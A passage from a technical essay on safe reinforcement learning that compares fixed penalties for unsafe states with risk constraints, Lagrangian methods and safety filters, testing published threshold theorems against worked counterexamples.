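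*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that depends on the probabilities of individual paths. A runtime assurance system switches control of a machine, such as an aircraft, between an experimental controller and a trusted backup. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible, for instance by using the experimental controller often, without ever entering an unsafe state.

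They begin with deterministic transitions, n states and rewards between 0 and r_max. In every unsafe state, they replace the reward with

−r_max / [γⁿ(1 − γ)]

Under a deterministic policy, an agent that ever reaches an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps. The discounted penalty for that one visit is then more than r_max/(1 − γ), the most the agent could earn in total, so an unsafe policy has a negative value. A safe policy has a value of at least zero, so the sign of the optimal value shows whether a safe policy exists.

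When transitions are random, an unsafe policy may incur the penalty only rarely. Miller and colleagues compensate by dividing the deterministic formula by the lowest probability of any n-step path. That probability is at least bⁿ, where b is the smallest non-zero transition probability. With n = 20 states, γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, the deterministic formula gives a penalty of about 82. If b is 0.1, the random version can require a penalty of up to 8 × 10²¹. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so adding a reward of 1 to such a number leaves it unchanged. Miller and colleagues mention the choice of data type as a reason for wanting an explicit formula. In their experiments, they replaced n with the maximum number of steps in an episode. For 400 steps and γ = 0.995, the deterministic formula gives a manageable penalty of about 1,500 times the largest reward.

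Their theorem defines a safe policy as one with no risk. If every policy carries some risk, the optimal value is negative and the theorem gives no further guarantee. Even its huge penalty may then fail to select the policy with the lowest risk. Suppose one action has no reward and a 50% chance of death, while another has a reward of 1 and a chance of death that is one in a million higher. With three states, γ = 0.9 and b of about one half, the formula gives a penalty of about 110 per step, equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 990. The agent takes the riskier action until the one-off penalty reaches a million. The difference between the two risks determines this threshold, and that difference can be much smaller than the probability of any path.

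### Goals and dead ends

The same problem arises in goal-based planning. In a stochastic shortest path problem, an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. The standard theory assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal. An agent that enters a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable, can accumulate costs forever. If every policy risks a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so they cannot be ranked by expected cost.

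Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) propose two remedies in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. The first is a finite penalty. In their example, a traveller with an expensive concert ticket remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. An ordinary flight is much cheaper, but the traveller may miss the connection. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the traveller can reasonably compare expected costs and take the ordinary flight.

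The obvious way to model dead ends is to charge the agent a penalty p when it enters one and then stop. But this can give a state from which the goal is still reachable a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε(p + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is ε(p + 1) + (1 − ε)p = p + ε, which is more than the dead end's cost of p. Kolobov and colleagues write that no increase in the penalty can resolve this paradox, but that is true only because the action's cost in their example grows with the penalty. If the action has a fixed cost c, the paradox disappears once p exceeds c/ε.

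Their solution is to let the agent give up in any state by paying p. The optimal cost J of a state is then

J(s) = min{ p, minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ] }

where C(s, a) is the cost of the action. Giving up works like an extra action that leads straight to the goal for a cost of p, so standard shortest-path algorithms apply. The planner also doesn't need a list of dead ends in advance. However, the agent may now give up on a goal that it could certainly reach. If the only route costs 10 and p is 8, it never sets out.

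For some tasks, no finite penalty seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where a dead end means someone dies. Under an infinite penalty, every policy that carries any risk has an infinite expected cost, so they use a lexicographic criterion instead, which ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties.

Solving this version takes two stages. The first finds the highest probability P∗(s) of reaching the goal from each state s and discards every action that lowers it. The second uses the remaining actions to minimise the expected cost of attempts that reach the goal. It multiplies the probability of each transition from s to s′ by P∗(s′)/P∗(s), which gives the probability of that transition among those attempts. The new problem has no dead ends, so the standard theory applies again.

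### When a finite penalty agrees with an infinite one

Kolobov and colleagues state that above some finite threshold, the finite-penalty and infinite-penalty models have the same optimal policies. They only sketch the proof, but the B/δ argument confirms the part about risk, which is that every optimal policy has the highest attainable probability of reaching the goal once p is large enough.

This can fail badly when the penalty equals the threshold. In the paper's example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of p = 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second, so a policy that fails half the time is also optimal. The returns differ by 2 and the risks by 0.5, so B/δ is 4, the penalty at which the two actions tie.

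The part about cost does not always hold, because the two models count different costs. The finite-penalty model includes what the agent spends before it fails, whereas the infinite-penalty model includes only the cost of successful attempts. Consider two routes that each reach the goal with probability one half:

- On the first route, the agent is equally likely to reach an easy state, from which it succeeds 90% of the time for free, or a hard state, from which it succeeds 10% of the time at a cost of 10.
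- On the second route, it pays 2 and succeeds half the time.

Only a tenth of the successes on the first route come through the hard state, so the average cost among successful attempts is 1, compared with 2 on the second route. But half of all attempts on the first route incur a cost of 10, so the average cost over all attempts is 5. A finite penalty p of more than 100 stops the agent from giving up in the hard state. The expected cost is then 5 + 0.5p on the first route and 2 + 0.5p on the second. The first route is therefore optimal under the infinite-penalty model, while the second is optimal under the finite-penalty model however large the penalty becomes.

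A later criterion removes the discrepancy. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (2017) proposes selecting the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the highest success probability. Otsubo (2024) explains in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* that this cost includes failed attempts, counted until the goal becomes unreachable. A large enough finite penalty ranks policies the same way, since it first minimises the failure probability and then this cost.

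Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but they find that a good value is usually easy to guess. On all 21 planning-competition problems they tried, most of which had unavoidable dead ends, a penalty of 500 gave policies that were optimal under both the finite-penalty and infinite-penalty models. Solving the problems with this penalty was also at least ten times faster than solving the infinite-penalty model directly. The difference was greatest when the agent could avoid dead ends completely, because the highest success probability is then 1 everywhere the agent can go, and the infinite-penalty algorithm has to examine every reachable state and action to confirm this.

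Raising the penalty from 500 to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, because the planner used rules that identified most dead ends immediately. Without those rules, the running time rose by orders of magnitude. A large penalty can slow planning because an algorithm that starts with an estimate of 0 for a dead end, where each step adds 1, may have to update that state p times before the estimate reaches a penalty of p.

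Even when a penalty minimises risk, the designer may not like the resulting policy. Otsubo argues that policies that put success probability first can be too conservative, and allows a chosen failure probability instead. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* argues that neither strict priority for success nor a penalty gives a human operator direct control over the trade-off. Strict priority leaves nothing to adjust, and tuning a penalty affects the failure probability only indirectly.

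### The Minmax penalty

Calculating B requires knowing the task rewards. In 2023, Nangue Tasse and colleagues proposed a threshold, called the Minmax penalty, that depends only on the range of the rewards and on how the environment behaves, so that a designer could use it for any task in that environment. As before, the penalty replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state, and the task has no discounting.

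As in deterministic tasks, the formula uses the diameter D, the largest expected number of steps before the task ends. For random transitions, it also needs a measure of how much the agent's choices affect the outcome. For any two different policies, find the state from which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and record that difference. The controllability C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the Minmax penalty is

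R̄ = (R_min − R_max) · D/C

or R_min, if that is lower. The theorem has two parts. If the reward for failing is below R̄, every optimal policy is safe. If it is above R̄, every optimal policy is unsafe.

The proof of the first part is the B/δ argument with (R_max − R_min)D in place of B and C in place of δ. Suppose that an optimal policy is unsafe, and compare it with a policy that is safest from every state. Choose the state from which their failure probabilities differ most, so that the difference is at least C. From that state, the unsafe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in ordinary rewards, because no policy takes more than D steps on average. But its probability of receiving the reward for failing is at least C higher. If that reward is below R̄, the expected loss exceeds the largest possible gain, so the unsafe policy is not optimal.

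Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small "chain-walk". From the start, the agent can try to move to a middle state or to an unsafe state, but with slip probability q it ends up in the one it didn't choose. From the middle state, it reaches the goal with probability 1 − q at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Each move has a reward of −1, except a move into the unsafe state, whose reward the designer chooses.

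This example can be solved exactly. Its controllability is |1 − 2q|, and its diameter is the larger of 2 and 1/(1 − q). Comparing the values of the two actions shows that the agent chooses the safer one when the reward for failing is below −(2 − q)/(1 − q).

| Slip probability q | Diameter D | Controllability C | Minmax penalty | True threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
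| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 0.02 | −100 | −2.96 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | −12.5 | −11 |

The formula is exact when there is no slipping. Near q = 0.5, the formula gives a very large penalty because the two actions have almost the same risk. But they also lead to almost the same rewards, so a much smaller penalty is enough. The true threshold grows when q is close to 1 because the agent may spend a long time trying to leave the middle state, which makes a quick failure more attractive.

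### Which parts of the theorem hold?

The table contradicts the second part of the theorem. At q = 0.25, a reward of −3 for failing is above the Minmax penalty of −4, yet it makes the optimal policy safe. In their own tests, Nangue Tasse and colleagues left the diameter out of the formula, which made the penalty smaller, and optimal policies were still safe for q near 0.5. They took this as evidence that controllability matters more than diameter, but it also shows that the Minmax penalty is not the smallest one that works.

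The counterexample also works without slipping. Suppose an agent can reach an unsafe exit in one step, a safe exit in one step, or another safe exit by a ten-step detour, with no randomness and a reward of −1 for every ordinary move. The diameter is 10, so with a controllability of 1 the Minmax penalty is −10. But the nearby safe exit has a total reward of −1, so any reward below −1 for failing is enough to make the agent avoid the unsafe exit. The detour raises the diameter without giving the agent any reason to fail. The same holds for any task rewards between −1 and 0, because the nearby exit's total never falls below −1. An upper limit on what an agent could gain by failing can prove that a penalty is sufficient, but not that a smaller one is insufficient unless some agent actually gains that much.

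This example also shows a problem with the definition of controllability. Taking the nearby safe exit and taking the detour are different policies, but both have zero probability of failure. The smallest difference in failure probability over all pairs of policies is therefore zero, and the formula divides by it. The same happens in the chain-walk, where both actions in the middle state have identical effects. Nangue Tasse and colleagues count only two of its policies as "relevant", but their definition doesn't include this restriction. Ignoring pairs of policies that are equally safe from every state fixes the problem. The proof of the first part still works, because it only compares an unsafe policy with a safe one.

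That proof also needs the range of rewards to include zero. If every ordinary move has a reward of −1, and R_min and R_max are both −1, the formula implies that any reward for failing below −1 is enough. But an agent ten steps from the goal would rather fail at once for −2 than reach the goal for −10. The range should therefore include the zero rewards that the agent receives after the task ends. R_max is then 0, and the Minmax penalty is −10 or lower.

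Finally, all unsafe states must have the same reward. The theorem requires only that each of these rewards be below R̄, but its proof uses a single value for all of them. The earlier example had two routes with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. With task rewards between 0 and 1 instead, D is 1 and C is 0.3, so R̄ is about −3.3. Rewards of −100 for the first route's hazard and −10 for the second's both satisfy the condition, but the agent still takes the second route, which is more likely to fail, because its expected loss is smaller. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest that future work give the penalty different weights.

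With these corrections, the first part of the theorem gives a valid sufficient penalty. It may still be hard to use, because C and D depend on every policy sure to end the task. By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had dropped the claim of an exact formula. They defined the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that works regardless of the task rewards, used D and C to bound it from below and above, and stated that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In the abstract of *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) do not claim an exact threshold. They present an algorithm that sets the penalty to the difference between the agent's highest and lowest estimated state values, and they justify this choice with experiments.

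### Can any penalty be enough?

Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) state a theorem in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* under which the size of the penalty hardly matters. They train agents with a "safeguard", a finite-state machine that tracks whether the agent has broken a safety rule. The rule can depend on the past. In a grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft, lava is unsafe until the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could, for instance, build a bridge. Adding the safeguard's state to the agent's state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again.

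Until a violation occurs, the agent receives the task reward, r_M. After a violation, the safeguard can never return to an acceptable state, and the agent receives r_N at every step. According to the theorem, if some policy can reach a desired state without a violation, then for any r_N below r_M, an optimal policy has the highest possible probability of avoiding violations.

The proof values every safe run at r_M/(1 − γ) and every unsafe run at r_N/(1 − γ). If S is the probability of staying safe, the value of a policy is

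[ r_M · S + r_N · (1 − S) ] / (1 − γ)

This rises with S whenever r_N is below r_M, so the safest policy is then the best one. But the formula assumes that the task reward is the same at every step and that a violation happens at the beginning.

If the task reward is constant, a policy without risk receives r_M forever. This is the highest possible total, so the theorem holds even if violations happen later. When some risk is unavoidable, the time of a violation matters, because an agent that postpones it collects r_M for longer. The theorem can then fail even with constant task rewards, for the same reason that a discounted agent may prefer certain death later.

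When task rewards vary, the condition of Omi and colleagues may not keep the agent safe, even if the agent could avoid all risk. The slide from the previous section is an example, with γ = 0.9, nine rewards of 1 before the violation and a value of 1 for staying put. Setting r_N to 0 satisfies the condition, because every task reward is positive. The slide is then worth about 6.13, so the agent takes it and is certain to fail. The agent stays off the slide only if r_N is below about −1.32.

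## Can a penalty replace a limit on risk?

So far, the designer has wanted the lowest risk available. Many designers would accept some risk in return for better performance, but would like to say how much. A constrained MDP lets them do so. With a limit of η on the discounted risk ρ, the problem is to

maximise G^π subject to ρ^π ≤ η

In a finite MDP where some policy meets the limit, there is always a penalty under which a solution to this problem is optimal. But other policies, including some that break the limit, are usually optimal under the same penalty.

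### A limit can call for a coin toss

Suppose the designer of the three-choice example sets a limit of 0.1. The direct route has a discounted risk of 0.2, which is too high. The detour has a risk of 0.0405, which uses less than half of the allowance. The agent does best by going direct with probability q and taking the detour otherwise, where

0.2q + 0.0405(1 − q) = 0.1

This gives q = 0.0595/0.1595, or about 0.37. The expected return is about 7.809, compared with 7.695 for always taking the detour. (The failure probability is 10.6%, because the limit applies to the discounted risk.)

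An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may need a randomized one. Randomizing lets the agent use its full risk allowance when that allowance falls between the risks of two deterministic policies.

When the coin sends the agent down the direct route, the agent faces a 20% chance of death, which is twice the limit. The policy complies only on average over many tosses. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2026) object that a limit on expected cost allows an agent to mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent excessive caution. With a limit of 0.02, for example, the agent would take the detour about half the time and otherwise stay put forever.

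Under a limit on risk, the best policy can also depend on how often episodes begin in each state. If half of all episodes started somewhere harmless and the limit applied to the average over episodes, an agent at the original start could take the direct route every time and still meet a limit of 0.1. Under a fixed penalty, its best choice at the original start wouldn't depend on how often episodes started elsewhere.

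### The multiplier is a penalty

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to charge for exceeding the limit. For a price p ≥ 0, the Lagrangian of a policy is

L(π, p) = G^π − p(ρ^π − η)

The penalty p is called a Lagrange multiplier. Since pη is the same for every policy, maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed p is equivalent to solving the penalised problem from the earlier sections, and the Lagrangian's maximum is V∗(p) + pη.

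Each penalty p gives an upper bound, V∗(p) + pη, on the return of any policy that meets the limit. Such a policy has ρ ≤ η, so its Lagrangian is at least its return, and V∗(p) + pη is at least its Lagrangian. The dual problem is to find the penalty that gives the lowest bound.

In the example, the bound is 8 at p = 0, 7.9 at p = 1 and about 7.99 at p = 5. Its lowest value is 7.809, at p = 1.91, where the direct route and the detour tie. The randomised policy has exactly this return. When the lowest upper bound equals the best achievable return, as it does here, strong duality holds and the "duality gap" is zero.

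The multiplier also measures how quickly the best return falls as the designer tightens the limit. At a limit of 0.1, tightening it by 0.01 lowers the best return by about 0.019. At a limit of 0.02, where the multiplier is 165, the same change lowers it by about 1.65.

### Why there is no duality gap

Strong duality can fail when the objective isn't concave, and the return of an MDP is generally not a concave function of the action probabilities. Describing a policy by its occupancy measure avoids this problem. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ.

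Return and risk are both linear in x. Write d(s, a) for the probability that action a leads directly from the non-fatal state s to a fatal state. Then

G = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and ρ = Σ d(s, a) x(s, a)

A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy if it balances in every non-fatal state s′:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the last sum runs over all states and actions. The left-hand side counts visits to s′, and the right-hand side counts arrivals there. In the example, if the agent goes direct with probability q, the detour's first state has occupancy 0.9(1 − q) and its second has occupancy 0.81(1 − q).

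The constrained MDP is now a linear programme, since it maximises a linear function of x subject to linear constraints. A solution x gives a policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σₐ′ x(s, a′). In states the agent never visits, the policy can take any action.

A linear programme with a finite solution has no duality gap. The dual here has one variable for each state, the state's value under the penalty, and one for the limit, the penalty itself. The linear programme also bounds how much randomness the agent needs. With n non-fatal states there are n balance equations and one limit, so some optimal solution has at most n + 1 non-zero entries. Every visited state needs at least one of these, so the agent has to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

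Similar results hold beyond finite MDPs. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) proves that stationary policies are optimal for discounted problems with countably many states and actions, and gives a linear programme for finding them. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) shows that, under suitable conditions, there is no duality gap for total costs with countably many states.

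Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality for continuous states and actions with bounded rewards. They show that averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of another policy, whose return and risk are the averages of the original two. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, as strong duality requires.

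They also assume Slater's condition, which means that some policy meets every limit with some margin. The condition fails when the limit on risk is zero, because no policy has negative risk. In a finite MDP, the linear programme makes the condition unnecessary.

Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks that can approximate any policy closely. If the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the policy's by at most ε in total, the occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1, differs by at most ε/(1 − γ). A close enough approximation can therefore make the loss in return as small as desired, but the bound is weak for far-sighted agents. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the policy allows an error of 1 in the occupancy measure, half the largest possible error.

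### Equal values, different policies

Strong duality guarantees that the two problems have the same optimal value, but not that they have the same optimal policies. At p = 1.91, the direct route, the detour and every mixture of them have a value of about 7.618, so all of them are optimal under the penalty. However, always going direct carries twice the permitted risk, and always taking the detour leaves more than half of the permitted risk unused. If p is slightly lower, only the direct route is optimal, and if it is slightly higher, only the detour is.

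The same penalty goes with every limit between 0.0405 and 0.2, so it can't tell the agent which of them the designer chose.

| Limit on discounted risk | Best policy within the limit | Penalties under which it is optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Stay put | About 165 or more |
| Between 0 and 0.0405 | Mix staying put with the detour | About 165 only, tied with others |
| 0.0405 | Detour | From about 1.91 to about 165 |
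| Between 0.0405 and 0.2 | Mix the detour with the direct route | About 1.91 only, tied with others |
| 0.2 or more | Direct | Up to about 1.91 |

A penalty can thus replace a limit when the limit equals the risk of a deterministic policy that is the only optimal one at some penalty. It can't replace a limit that falls between these risk values.

Massiani and colleagues make this argument with a simpler example. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take an action that earns 1 and then kills it. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. The fatal action carries a discounted risk of 0.1, so the best policy within the limit takes it with probability 0.1. With the matching penalty of 10, the fatal action is worth zero, the same as staying, so taking it with any probability from 0 to 1 is optimal.

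(The penalty is 10 because it arrives one step after the reward. If both arrived together, it would be 1. The example also treats the choice as made once. If an agent that stays can choose again at every step, the right probability is about 0.091 per step.)

They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. A limit of zero is different because an average risk of zero means that no run fails, so the designer can impose the limit by removing actions from the MDP. This leaves an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy that doesn't depend on where episodes start.

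A limit of zero is also the only one for which the designer can't set the penalty too high. For a limit of 0.0405, a penalty of 100 works, but a penalty of 200 makes the agent stay put and give up 6.695 of return.

### Adjusting the penalty does not remove the tie

Instead of fixing the penalty, the designer can adjust it. Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy under the current penalty and updating the penalty:

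p ← max{0, p + κ(ρ − η)}

where κ is a step size. The penalty rises while the risk is above the limit and falls while it is below. Paternain and colleagues argued in 2019 that such methods converge to the optimal solution, under mild conditions. Two years later, the same four researchers showed that in general they don't, in Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

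The counterexample is a monitoring task with a base and two regions. From the base, the agent must move to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and, within that limit, as much time as possible at the base. It is optimal to choose between the two available actions with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

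No fixed set of rewards makes the agent do this reliably. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and w for each step in either region. If w is below 1, the agent never stays in a region, so it spends half its time at the base and cannot spend two thirds in the regions. If w is above 1, it stays in one region forever. If w equals 1, all policies earn the same reward, including those that never visit the second region. Unequal rewards for the two regions only make the agent prefer one of them.

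The three-choice example shows how a primal-dual method handles such a tie. Suppose a company runs many identical agents one after another and updates the penalty after each, using the known risk of the chosen route. When the penalty is below 1.91, the agent goes direct and the penalty rises by 0.1κ. When it is above 1.91, the agent takes the detour and the penalty falls by 0.0595κ. These changes must balance in the long run, so about 37% of the agents go direct, which is the optimal proportion. But none of the individual policies is optimal for the constrained problem. If the company stops updating and keeps the latest policy, all later agents will take the same route.

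Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multiplier after training, while the agent acts. They add the multiplier to the agent's state and train a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for each of its values. They assume, among other things, that some policy meets every limit with a margin. Under these assumptions, the agent meets the limits in the long run with probability one, and its average reward is below the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

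Their guarantee concerns long-run averages, which suits a patrol that can make up for neglecting a region by visiting it more often later. An agent that has entered a fatal state can't make up for it, so the average has to be over many agents or episodes.

### When is a fixed penalty the better choice?

The advantages of fixed penalties are mostly practical. There is only one objective, so any algorithm for ordinary MDPs applies, and the designer gets a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, with no multiplier to update during deployment. If a cost can be compared with the task reward, as when a delivery company pays for each damaged parcel, a penalty equal to that cost also describes the problem correctly, and no limit is needed.

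Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, accept that argument for soft preferences, but they argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their reasons is that the penalised and constrained problems can have different solutions. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 for c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for c above 1, which is stricter than necessary. At c = 1, both endpoints are optimal and π/6 is still worse than either.

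This failure is worse than the one in a constrained MDP, where the right policy at least ties for best, because an MDP agent can randomise. If a designer forbids randomising, the same failure appears in an MDP. For example, if the three-choice example had a fourth route with a return of 7.75 and a discounted risk of 0.1, that route would be the best deterministic policy within a risk limit of 0.1. But it would never be optimal under a penalty, because either the direct route or the detour would beat it whatever the size of the penalty.

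They also object that penalties are hard to tune. The designer knows the limit but not the penalty that matches it, and testing each guess may take a full training run. When Ramirez and colleagues required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, a bisection search for the penalty took seven runs. In a classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest penalised model.

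They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty. The comparison still shows why a step size is easier to choose than a penalty. A bad step size mainly slows or destabilises the search for the right solution, while a bad penalty changes the problem being solved.

The last argument against replacing a limit with a penalty is about accountability. Others can check whether an agent stays within a stated limit, and they can see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning. This objection applies even where penalties are mathematically sound, although a designer could answer it by publishing a limit and testing the penalised agent against it.

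Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constraints have problems too. The multiplier can oscillate or diverge, and a model that meets a limit on its training data may not meet it on new data. Even on the cosine example, the simplest Lagrangian method doesn't converge without extra damping. They also point out that a multiplier that keeps growing often means no solution meets the limit, which a fixed penalty wouldn't reveal.

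The case for using a limit instead of a penalty is weaker when an agent must avoid failure completely and is able to, because any penalty above a certain threshold then makes the optimal policies avoid failure, as the limit would.

### Charging only for the excess

An ordinary penalty charges for all risk, including the risk that the designer allows. Suppose it applied only to the part above the limit, so that the agent maximised

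G − c · max{0, ρ − η}

This is an exact penalty function for any c above the matching multiplier p∗. To see why, let G∗ be the best return within the limit. By strong duality, no policy has a penalised value above G∗ − p∗η at p∗, so every policy satisfies

G ≤ G∗ + p∗(ρ − η)

If a policy exceeds the limit, subtracting the penalty c(ρ − η) from both sides leaves at most G∗ − (c − p∗)(ρ − η), which is below G∗ when c > p∗. Policies within the limit incur no penalty, so the best of them is optimal. In the three-choice example with a limit of 0.1, going direct with probability 0.37 is the only optimal choice for any c above 1.91.

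This penalty can't be written as a reward, because whether a death incurs it depends on the policy's risk over all possible runs, which the agent's current state doesn't record. The Bellman equation therefore no longer applies. When the limit is zero, the excess is the risk itself, so the formula reduces to G − cρ, an ordinary penalty on entering a fatal state. The zero-risk threshold theorem is a special case in which an exact penalty can also be written as a reward.

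The exact penalty has a corner at the limit, which can cause trouble for gradient-based methods. Squaring the excess removes the corner but also makes the penalty for a tiny violation almost zero. With a penalty of (c/2)(ρ − η)², the agent in the example exceeds the limit by 1.91/c when c is at least about 19, so no finite c removes the violation completely. Its risk is about 0.119 at c = 100 and about 0.102 at c = 1000.

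A Lagrange multiplier can supply the pressure that a squared penalty lacks at the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian when the policy breaks the limit, and makes the penalty larger where changes to the policy have little effect on risk. This is meant to correct violations quickly while the multiplier is still adjusting. Because the squared term and its gradient are zero within the limit, the method keeps the same candidate solutions as the original constrained problem. In an example with a tie, it would rule out policies that break the limit but not those that leave some of the allowed risk unused.

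### Keeping a running total

When the agent can leave unsafe states, the designer may care about the number of unsafe steps in each run as well as the average across runs. Suppose the limit is 25. One policy takes exactly 25 unsafe steps in every run, while another takes none in 90% of runs and 250 in the rest. Both average 25, so a fixed penalty per unsafe step lowers their expected returns equally, whatever its size. A penalty only on unsafe steps beyond 25 in each run distinguishes the policies, because the first never incurs it and the second exceeds the limit by an average of 22.5 steps per run.

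To respond to such a penalty, the agent has to know how much of the budget it has used. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add this running total to the state and divide it by γ at each step to account for discounting. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a discounted budget of 10 that incurs a cost of 1 has 9 left, which becomes 9/0.9 = 10 at the next step. It can therefore incur a cost of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

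When the state includes the total cost so far, the agent can take fewer risks as its budget runs out. The designer can also change the budget after training, because it is an input to the policy. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compare two versions of their agent on a simulated driving task. The version with a limit on average cost stayed just under budget on average but often went over it, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The version with a limit on the excess rarely went over budget and lost relatively little return.

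They also describe several earlier methods that track accumulated cost. Some add a penalty once the agent exceeds the budget, and one ends the episode at that point. Ending the episode deters the agent only if it has future rewards to lose.

A running total doesn't help with fatal states, because the agent's count of deaths is zero until it dies, and after that it makes no more decisions.

### Filtering out unsafe actions

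A third option is to leave the rewards alone and use a safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this reduces the agent's performance.

They define the safe set as the viability kernel, and an action is safe if every state it might lead to is in this set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. They prove that an agent that starts in the safe set and trains behind a perfect filter never fails, even while learning. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment. If the learned policy is within ε of optimal in that environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

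The last claim holds because the filter gives each unsafe action the same effect as some safe action and leaves the safe actions unchanged. The agent can therefore achieve exactly what a safe policy could achieve, so its best policy in the filtered environment does as well as the best safe policy.

The filter has to stay in place after training. In the three-choice example, a perfect filter replaces both risky routes with staying put, so all three choices are worth 1. A policy that always proposes the direct route is then optimal, but without the filter it has a 20% chance of killing the agent.

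A perfect filter gives the same result as a penalty above the threshold, and the designer doesn't have to calculate the threshold. But the designer does have to know the safe set, which may be just as hard to find. If the filter blocks too much, the agent loses return. If it fails to block the direct route, an agent without a penalty takes that route, because it earns 8 instead of 1. A designer who doubts the filter can add a penalty as well. The penalty would have no effect with a perfect filter, since the agent would never incur it, but it would discourage unsafe actions that an imperfect filter allowed.

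Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used a fallback policy and a safety estimate learned beforehand. The first filter judged proposed actions by the estimate alone. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

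Over five training runs per task, the second filter had no violations. The first had some, because its estimates were imperfect, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Both filters gave final returns at least as high as those methods. On the circle task, the second filter also made learning faster, probably because the car wasted less time on fast driving that ended at the wall.

The zero refers only to training for the task, after the filter existed. It also depended on an accurate simulator and on a stationary car being safe, which wouldn't be true of an aircraft in flight. Oh and colleagues say that exact methods for computing the safe set don't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and their car tasks have more than 40 observations. Such a filter also can't express a risk limit of 0.1. If every action carries some risk, the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

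## What happens when the agent has to learn under the penalty?

The threshold theorems describe an agent that already has an optimal policy. A learning agent has to find one by trying actions, often choosing some at random, so it may have accidents before it knows what to avoid. It estimates values from a limited number of noisy outcomes, often with a neural network. A penalty that is large enough in theory can therefore fail in practice, and two penalties with the same optimal policy can produce very different behaviour during learning.

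### Exploring next to a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a well-known example set on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares in between are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1. Falling off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, so the best path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves.

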